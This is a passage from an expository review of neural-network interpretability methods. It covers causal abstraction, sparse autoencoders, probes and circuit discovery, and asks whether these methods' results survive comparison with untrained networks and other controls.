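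Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the network depends on either subspace. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the style subspace from an image model could have similarly little effect. Saha and colleagues accept that the next step is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

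### How easily a search can succeed

In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover published a theorem that shows how much freedom a high-dimensional space gives us. Take N points in d dimensions and colour each one red or blue. Assume the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on the same plane through the origin. (A "plane" here has one dimension fewer than the space.) The number of colourings for which some plane through the origin has all the red points on one side and all the blue points on the other is

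2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 100 points in 100 dimensions this comes to 2¹⁰⁰, which is every possible colouring. For 200 points it is exactly half of them, and for 300 points it is fewer than one in a hundred million.

If we label 1,000 sentences by tossing a coin, a layer with 1,000 neurons will almost certainly contain a direction that separates heads from tails perfectly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has a subspace for the coin toss.

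We can catch this mistake by testing the direction on new sentences, where it will be right only about half the time. Saha and colleagues did test their maps on new trials, pictures and sentences. But such tests only rule out fits that arose by chance. If the labels record something real, such as whether a sentence mentions a man or a woman, the direction will work on new sentences even if the network doesn't use that information.

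Saha and colleagues also ran controls with labels unrelated to the network. When they shuffled the correct answers in the motion and colour experiment and searched again, the index fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009. The shuffled answers are the fairer comparison, since no search was run to improve the random maps. With random labels for content and style, the image ratios fell to about 1. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was, which is the correct result because anything that identifies the picture also identifies the digit.

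These controls are good evidence that a flexible map does not produce modules by itself, but Saha and colleagues did not test untrained networks. This matters most for the image results, because colour and texture differ from shape in the pictures themselves. A network with random weights might preserve enough of that difference for a linear map to find it, and then we would learn little about training from the separation.

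The search procedure also accounts for part of the rise in scores from rotations to linear maps. For the 11-task networks, each linear map started from the best rotation, and the program kept whichever version did best on a rough dissociation score. This procedure doesn't explain the tanh networks' increase from 0.08 to 0.37 when rotations replaced groups of neurons.

### What the bound on the map does

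To ablate one coordinate of z, we read its value as a weighted sum of the activations, then subtract that amount along some direction. The direction we read is the same as the direction we change if the map is a rotation, but the two can differ for other linear maps. In the example with activations a + b and b, we read a as the first activation minus the second, but remove it by changing only the first. Those directions are 45 degrees apart.

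If the condition number is κ, the angle θ between them must satisfy

cos θ ≥ 2κ / (κ² + 1)

A condition number of 1 allows no angle, 2 allows up to 37 degrees, 10 allows up to 79 degrees, and 10,000 allows almost exactly 90 degrees. Some of the linear maps for image models had condition numbers of around 10,000, which hardly restricts the angle. But Saha and colleagues also found good separation with much smaller condition numbers.

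A large angle can make an ablation misleading. Suppose a coordinate is large during task A and zero during task B. Ablating it shifts the network's activity during A but not during B. If the shift is in a direction that would disrupt any task, A will fail and B will be unaffected, even if the network never used the signal we read. Two such coordinates could produce a double dissociation in a network that merely distinguishes between its tasks.

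This probably doesn't explain the results for the 11-task networks. Each task has its own cue, so the networks can tell overlapping tasks apart too, yet pairs of overlapping tasks hardly dissociated. The objection also doesn't apply to the score of 0.37, which came from a rotation. It is a bigger concern for the motion and colour result, since only linear maps produced it. One could check that result by shifting the activity by the same amount during the other task. If that task failed too, the damage would come from the shift and not from the loss of anything specific to motion or colour.

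### Causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a subspace matters for a task, but not what the subspace computes. Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. A researcher writes down an algorithm and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, works out whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. To test whether part of a network holds the result for the first pair, a researcher would do the following:

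1. Run the network on two matching pairs, for which the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on another input whose first pair doesn't match.
3. Copy the activity of the suspected part from the second run into the first.
4. Check the answer. The algorithm would now have "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so the network should answer "no".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer, which we can call the swap accuracy. A part that passes this test is functionally specialised in an informative sense, because we know what it computes and how the rest of the network uses the result. That knowledge is close to the full description Miłkowski wanted for mental modules.

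In a network trained on this task, earlier work by Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that passed the test, but did find subspaces that passed after a rotation. The usual way to find such a rotation is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed. The search is therefore optimized for the same test used to judge its result, so whether it can fail depends on which maps it is allowed to use.

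### Any network, any algorithm

If there is no limit on the map, the test is worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map will align any network with any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
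- In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each input produces its own pattern of activation, so the pattern identifies the input. The proof builds a map that makes every coordinate identify the input by itself, so we can look up any variable in the algorithm from a single coordinate. Swapping coordinates then creates combinations that no real input produces. The proof assigns each of these combinations to an unused pattern of activation for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such patterns exist.

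This proof requires little of the network beyond telling inputs apart and being able to give each answer. The map carries out the rest of the algorithm, much as a codebook can turn a list of random numbers into a poem.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the design behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second when their weights are random. The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, so it leaves open whether any search would find it.

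To test this, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models of several sizes and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They trained a separate neural network that can run in both directions to serve as the map. With this map, untrained models of every size reached a swap accuracy of about 100%, although they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

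Restricting the map to a rotation restored some of the difference. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect swap accuracy both before and after that point. With a rotation, swap accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to use a particular algorithm, so the right answer to the test was known. The networks had to evaluate "A and B, or B and C", which is logically the same as "B, and either A or C". In networks trained to work out the two "and" statements first, rotations gave nearly perfect swap accuracy for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. The more powerful maps gave nearly perfect scores for both, so a researcher using them could not have told which algorithm the network had learned.

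The result also depended on the test data. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new names, it failed on the untrained model and still worked perfectly on the trained one. Holding back sentences was therefore not enough, because the map could rely on names from the training data.

When a search fails, even with a powerful map, the result may show only that the search was too weak. In the task with two pairs of shapes, one proposed algorithm copied the first shape. Its swap accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, although the network's activations did seem to identify the shape. Sutter and colleagues think their map was not powerful enough.

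### Rocks, walls and computers

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object goes through the states of any simple program. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. A rock's atoms move constantly, so the rock passes through physical states 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we call states 1 and 3 "A" and states 2 and 4 "B", the rock has run the program. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program.

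David Chalmers replied that, besides having a few matching states, the object must be one that would have gone into the right state if it had started in a different one or received a different input. He also requires that the program's state have several components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies. The rock fails because calling its third state "A" doesn't establish what would have happened under other conditions.

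The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is narrower than Putnam's argument in that it covers only algorithms that give the right answers for a task the network can do. But much of Chalmers's reply does not rule out the implementations it allows, because swapping activity tests what would have happened in other conditions, and the coordinates count as separate parts. However, each coordinate can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the whole layer, and the researcher can choose the function after deciding what to find. Chalmers's reply therefore works for networks only if we have a reason to accept some parts and reject others, and counting a calculator's modules raised the same difficulty. Geiger and colleagues accordingly define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and add that lax limits may lead us to credit a system with too many representations.

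### Misleading swaps

The theorem no longer applies if the map is limited to rotations or linear maps, but a successful swap can still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping activity in a subspace can change a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. The information that changes the answer can come from a direction that itself has no effect on the model's output.

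*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how this can happen. Suppose a language model uses one direction in its activations to choose between "is" and "are". We add a neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. We connect the neuron's output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before.

We take a sentence about a man and swap in activity from a sentence about a woman, along the diagonal between the new neuron's axis and the "is/are" direction. The gender neuron differs by 2 between the sentences. Because the diagonal is at 45 degrees to both directions, the swap raises the gender neuron by 1 and also moves the activity by 1 along the "is/are" direction. If that is enough to change the verb, the model will continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". We have then created a connection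 between gender and verb just by rotating the direction we swap along. The result makes it look as if the model itself chooses its verbs by gender.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations anyone would want to accept. A network may write a variable along one direction and read it along a slightly different one, as in the example with a + b and b. The write direction then has a component that has no effect on later layers, but the variable is real. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps.

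The objection to the definition seems right, but it does not show that a successful swap is sufficient evidence. Makelov and colleagues never claimed that swaps are useless. They ask what further evidence would show that a subspace is the one the model uses, so the two sides are closer than the word "illusion" suggests.

Later work on parasite features avoids the problem with the definition. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, and neither direction has to be dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always combine two such directions if the activations are well enough separated, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

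They then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, they searched for a subspace in which a masculine subject leads to a singular verb and a feminine one to a plural verb. No competent model of English follows this rule. Rotations had some effect. Maps that combined a rotation with a two-dimensional linear map had a strong effect, including on new sentences.

A second case is more worrying because the feature is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores the carry in a subspace, swapping it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find such a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps found one with high swap accuracy. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed it, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with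 99.1% before the removal and about 99.1% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model might have compensated for the loss, but this is strong evidence that it did not need the subspace to add.

They suggest moving the activity to every point in the two-dimensional space and plotting what happens. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

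These cases also show a gap in controls that use random labels. Gender is a real property that a model represents, so a map that uses it will work on new data and score far better than one fitted to shuffled labels. A better control would use a real property that should not affect the output.

### Which limits have an independent reason?

A limit on the map helps only if we can justify it independently of the answer it gives. Limiting the map to single neurons is well justified in brains, because an injury destroys cells rather than directions in an abstract space. In artificial networks, the rule f acts on each neuron separately, so neurons have a special status where f applies. But later layers can easily read mixtures of neurons, and a definition that ignores these mixtures will miss real divisions.

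The reason to allow only linear maps is that neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can read any direction in one step. It cannot do the work of an eight-layer map in one step. More generally, the map should not do more computation than the parts of the network that use the variable. This rule would sometimes permit non-linear maps. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored each symbol's position in the size of the activity along a direction, which no linear map can read properly.

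The limit to rotations is harder to defend as a definition. Suppose we double a neuron's output and halve every weight applied to it. The network produces the same outputs, but the angles between directions have changed, so two modules that a rotation could separate before may no longer be separable by any rotation. It seems wrong for such a change to destroy a module. Rotations are still useful in experiments, because an ablation then removes activation along the same directions it reads.

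Researchers can set the bound on the condition number by testing cases where they know the answer, since no particular bound follows from how networks work. The maps should find the right algorithm in networks trained to use it, and nothing in untrained networks, for shuffled labels, or for a rule such as choosing verbs by gender. The two-dimensional maps in *Parasite Features* fail the gender test when researchers judge them by swaps alone. Any claim based on swaps with linear maps therefore also needs an ablation, or other evidence that the network uses the subspace when nobody intervenes.

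## Do interpretability methods also find features and circuits in untrained networks?

The searches in the previous section began with a variable the researcher had chosen, such as the carry in a sum. Many interpretability researchers instead use a program to break a layer's activity into a long list of features, then find out what each feature responds to. Others look for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out one behaviour. Both are candidates for modules, since a feature responds to a narrow range of inputs and a circuit has a specific function. But the same methods might find equally good features and circuits in an untrained network.

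### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for listing features is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It learns to rebuild each activation vector h as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The autoencoder has many more directions than the layer has neurons, but nearly all the weights f must be zero at any one time. For a layer with 1,000 neurons, it might have 64,000 directions and use only 32 of them for each word. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent responds to one concept. The autoencoder has so many latents because a layer may represent many more concepts than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions.

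64,000 latents are too many to check by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages in which a latent was active and writes a short explanation, such as "names of rivers". It then uses the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked words in a set of passages. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect explanation gives 1.

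### The same scores without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network;
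- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words (or parts of words) when they enter the network;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice.

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the first four versions overlapped, while the fifth version's scores stayed close to 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well by several measures. The explanation scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier study where the scores did separate trained one-layer models from random ones.

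The fifth version shows that the scoring method can return a negative result, but it does so when a network's activity has no consistent relation to the words. A network that has learned nothing can still have such a relation. Suppose an untrained network represents "table" by a random vector. The vector is the same every time, so it leaves a recognisable trace after passing through random weights, and the autoencoder may learn a latent for it. "Responds to the word 'table'" is then a correct explanation, and its high score is justified. If specialisation for a narrow range of inputs is enough to make something a module, untrained networks may have thousands of modules. Miłkowski made much the same point about physical computers.

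Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. But entropy can also be high without abstraction. It was consistently high in the version with noisy embeddings because the latents there did not respond specifically to any particular word.

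Random networks may score well because text already has the kind of structure that autoencoders detect, and random weights preserve it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the short list z of active causes stays the same. Random networks may also add such structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could describe the output with fewer active latents than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. The second would be more worrying, because some of the apparent features would then come from neither the text nor training.

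Heap and colleagues' result is about averages over many latents, and they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. A trained model could have some latents for single words and others for abstract ideas, and still have the same average score as a random model with only single-word latents. We therefore cannot use the average as evidence of learned features, but a particular latent might still be a learned feature.

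One can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some parts are frozen during training. When predicting a property of a text from five latents, the frozen versions did only 3% to 8% worse. This raises a different concern from Heap and colleagues', because the language model was trained in every case. The result suggests that much of an autoencoder's success on such tests does not depend on finding the right directions.

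### Words and concepts

A control from June 2026 seems to give the opposite result. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts without training an autoencoder. They take each coordinate of a model's activation vector separately and keep only its sign. For a concept such as animals, they compare p, the share of animal words for which the coordinate is positive, with q, the share for the rest of the vocabulary:

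score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 40% of other words scores 0.75, the threshold for using it to detect the concept.

| Model | Concepts detected, trained | Concepts detected, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

They also ran a search that starts from a seed word instead of a list of concepts. It finds words with similar patterns of signs and sorts them into groups. Starting from "France", it separated capital cities from other countries. It found tens or hundreds of thousands of groups in the trained models, but 0, 0 and 1 out of a possible 200 in the untrained models. The one group contained "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

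Both studies can be right because they measure different things. The score that Heap and colleagues used is high if a latent responds consistently to anything we can describe, including a single word. Nalagatla and colleagues require the network to have similar representations for many words that people group together. An untrained network can easily have a detector for "cat" and another for "dog", but without training, nothing makes its representations of the two words similar.

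Their control was almost certain to come out negative. If word vectors are random, each coordinate is positive for about half of all words. For a set of 50 words, that share typically varies by about 7 percentage points either way, and the best of a few thousand coordinates will differ from one half by about 25 points, which gives a score of about 0.62. A score of 0.75 needs a difference of 50 points, which would hardly ever happen by chance with sets of this size. The best coordinates in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models averaged 0.61 and 0.60, about what we would expect by chance. Mistral's averaged 0.68. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute such scores to similarities between the input vectors, but Mistral's smaller vocabulary may also have left some concepts with fewer words, which makes high scores by chance more likely. They used only one set of random weights for each model.

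The control shows that the method does not find concepts in every network with the right architecture. But the embeddings alone contained nearly all of the concepts, so the control does not show that the layers of a trained network compute them. In Gemma and the smaller Qwen model, all 175 concepts were detectable before any layer had processed the words. A harder test would keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers.

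### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. They found points in its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The methods tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 points has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will appear to respond by chance.

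*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat untrained networks as their own dead salmon. They should run the whole analysis on B random networks as well as on the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Filan and colleagues used the same logic to compare clusters in trained networks with those in shuffled ones.

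The paper's experiments apply this test to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's activations. One set of probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network passes on enough information about a review's words for a probe to use, and a review that contains "terrible" is probably negative. Probes that identified parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random copies, but only at the middle layers.

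A third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers, which is the harder test that Nalagatla and colleagues did not run. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of a place from its name, using a Pythia model with 160 million weights. They explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the names had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, so training them did add something. But much of the "map" was already in the embeddings, and someone who compared the trained layers only with guessing would have credited the layers with all of it.

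### How researchers find and score a circuit

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Researchers who look for circuits intervene on the network instead, so their claims are about what its parts do. A standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same kind of task as the one with Juana and Kristi. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

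The candidate parts include attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. One can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and other components, with an edge from one node to another if the second uses the first one's output. A circuit is any part of this graph that connects the input to the output. Researchers usually find a circuit by changing components one at a time, measuring the effect on the answer, and keeping those that matter.

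To score a circuit, they do the following:

1. Run the whole model and record the lead of "Mary" over "John".
2. Run the model on a similar prompt with key words changed, so that it no longer points to "Mary", and store all the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace everything that passes along edges outside the circuit with the stored activations.
4. Compare the new lead of "Mary" with the first one.

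If the lead is 3.5 in the whole model and 3.0 when only the circuit works normally, the squared difference is 0.25. The average squared difference over many prompts measures the circuit's faithfulness, and a lower average means a more faithful circuit.

This measure would be misleading in an untrained network. Such a network has not learned to favor "Mary" over "John", so the lead would probably be close to zero whatever we did to the network. Almost any circuit, even a nearly empty one, would then match the whole model. Faithfulness is informative only if the model can do the task, so researchers who apply the method to untrained networks should also report whether the circuit gives the right answer.

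### Statistical tests of published circuits

Researchers can also compare a circuit with other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six circuits. Programmers had written two of them directly into a model's weights, and other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. Shi and colleagues first set three strict tests:

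- Equivalence: on any given prompt, the circuit is as likely to outperform the whole model as the other way round.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, how well the rest does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the whole model did.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges from random paths that the researchers add to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
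|---|---|---|---|
| Two written by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a program's documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The tests can identify real circuits, as they did with the handwritten ones, and some proposed circuits fail them. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

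The published circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. A large random circuit can easily lack an essential edge, so its size does little to make it faithful. Removing the indirect object circuit also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size.

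That last result is weaker than it looks. For both the indirect object and greater-than tasks, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced activations with those from a changed prompt, but not when they set them to zero. One possible reason is that some heads lower the correct answer's score. If those heads stay active after the circuit that outweighs them is removed, the model may score the wrong name higher, whereas a model with everything replaced scores neither name higher. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

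The claim that these circuits matter is not empty, because most parts of the network fail the same tests. But the strict claim that GPT-2 small uses only this circuit for this task is false.

### Many circuits in one small network

Even a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own.

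These 85 circuits also had 45,543 possible interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count outputs above 0.25 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if we set the threshold at 0.75, it computes "and". Both readings fit all the data, and such choices at different neurons combine to give many interpretations of the whole circuit.

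They then used causal abstraction to look for particular algorithms in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed every swap test. Together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways. Each way matched parts of an algorithm to groups of whole neurons, so the result does not depend on the very flexible maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

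When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each function. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

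Some of this variety is trivial, because adding an edge that does nothing to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and both are counted. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest circuit, but found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also ask whether we need a single explanation. Any working circuit is enough for predicting or controlling the network, but the claim that the network computes "or" in its first layer rules out the alternatives, and the usual tests do not justify ruling them out.

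All the networks in these main experiments had learned their task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues as showing that exhaustive searches of toy models also find many incompatible explanations in random networks. It argues that circuits have this problem because networks contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and that the main remedy is more precise interventions.

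### The smallest set of heads

More recent tests are narrower. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, look for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. For indirect objects, they take two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the correct answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. They run the model on the first prompt but, at the last word only, replace the outputs of some heads with their outputs on the second. The swap succeeds if the model now scores the second prompt's answer above the first's.

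Swapping all 144 heads recreates the second run at that point, so it succeeds whenever the model gets the second prompt right. Any model that can do the task therefore has some set of heads that carries the answer, so the informative claim is that three heads are enough. In GPT-2 small, one set of three heads succeeded more than 90% of the time, and no single head or pair did. In five other models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, two heads were enough, and in each model only one of the 10,296 possible pairs worked.

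This answer is much more definite than the one Méloux and colleagues obtained, partly because the question is different. Larger sets that contain the right pair would often succeed too, but He and colleagues ask only for the smallest. They also ask only where the answer is at the last step, not how the earlier parts of the model computed it. The size of the set also depends on the threshold. When they required 95% success instead of 90%, some of the five models needed three heads.

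The six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so good performance does not determine the circuit. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single moment in its training, although one 2024 study found that high-level mechanisms stay similar across training and model size. They also note that two autoencoders can learn different features just because they started from different random values.

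He and colleagues also found a problem similar to the one in the dead salmon study. A researcher who tries hundreds of sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and reports the best one will often overestimate its success rate. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly reported a success 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time. Their own test draws new prompts until the evidence is strong enough to limit false claims to 5%. In 3,600 trials on false claims of this kind, it accepted none.

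They then recorded 223 claims about seven newer language models before testing them on fresh prompts, and the test confirmed 220. That rate is high because a pilot study had already selected claims that were likely to be true. The trials with false claims show that the test doesn't accept nearly everything. An untrained network would very probably fail it, since the network would choose the right name only about half the time and no set of heads could be expected to reach 90%.

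### What an untrained network can show

Researchers have used several kinds of comparison for features and circuits, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a better score in the real case rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | The architecture and inputs produce the score by themselves |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The architecture, inputs and embeddings | The trained layers add nothing to the embeddings |
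| Random circuit of the same size | The trained network | Any part of that size would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The network's activations | The method can fit any labels |

A result can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. The BERT probes for film reviews would easily beat shuffled labels, because they predicted the real labels for new reviews much better than guessing, but they did not beat untrained networks. The indirect object circuit beat random circuits, so it is an unusual part of GPT-2 small. That comparison does not show how the circuit arose, but training is the obvious explanation because an untrained model could not do the task.

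The choice of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that trained models resembled models with random weights of the same size as the trained weights more than they resembled models from before the first training step. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. If they are right, some of the difference between a trained model and one from before training comes from the size of the weights rather than from what the model learned to represent. The studies of clusters avoid this problem by shuffling the trained weights, which keeps their sizes the same.

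If a trained and an untrained network score the same, the feature may still be real and the trained network may still use it. For example, both networks may have a latent for the word "not", but only the trained one is likely to use it to answer questions correctly. Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention. Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs that marked a concept while a trained model was running, and the model became less likely to produce words for that concept. Flipping random signs had no such effect. This is better evidence that the model uses the concept than any comparison of detection scores.

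A network with random weights can still contain mechanisms. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of a transformer and left all its other weights random. The resulting models could still carry out some algorithms, so the random layers must already have contained operations that suitable embeddings could use. A circuit found in those layers might therefore be real, even though training never changed its weights. Ordinary untrained networks are different because their embeddings have not been fitted to their layers. The same is true of the models in which Heap and colleagues combined trained embeddings with random layers, since those embeddings had been trained to work with other weights.
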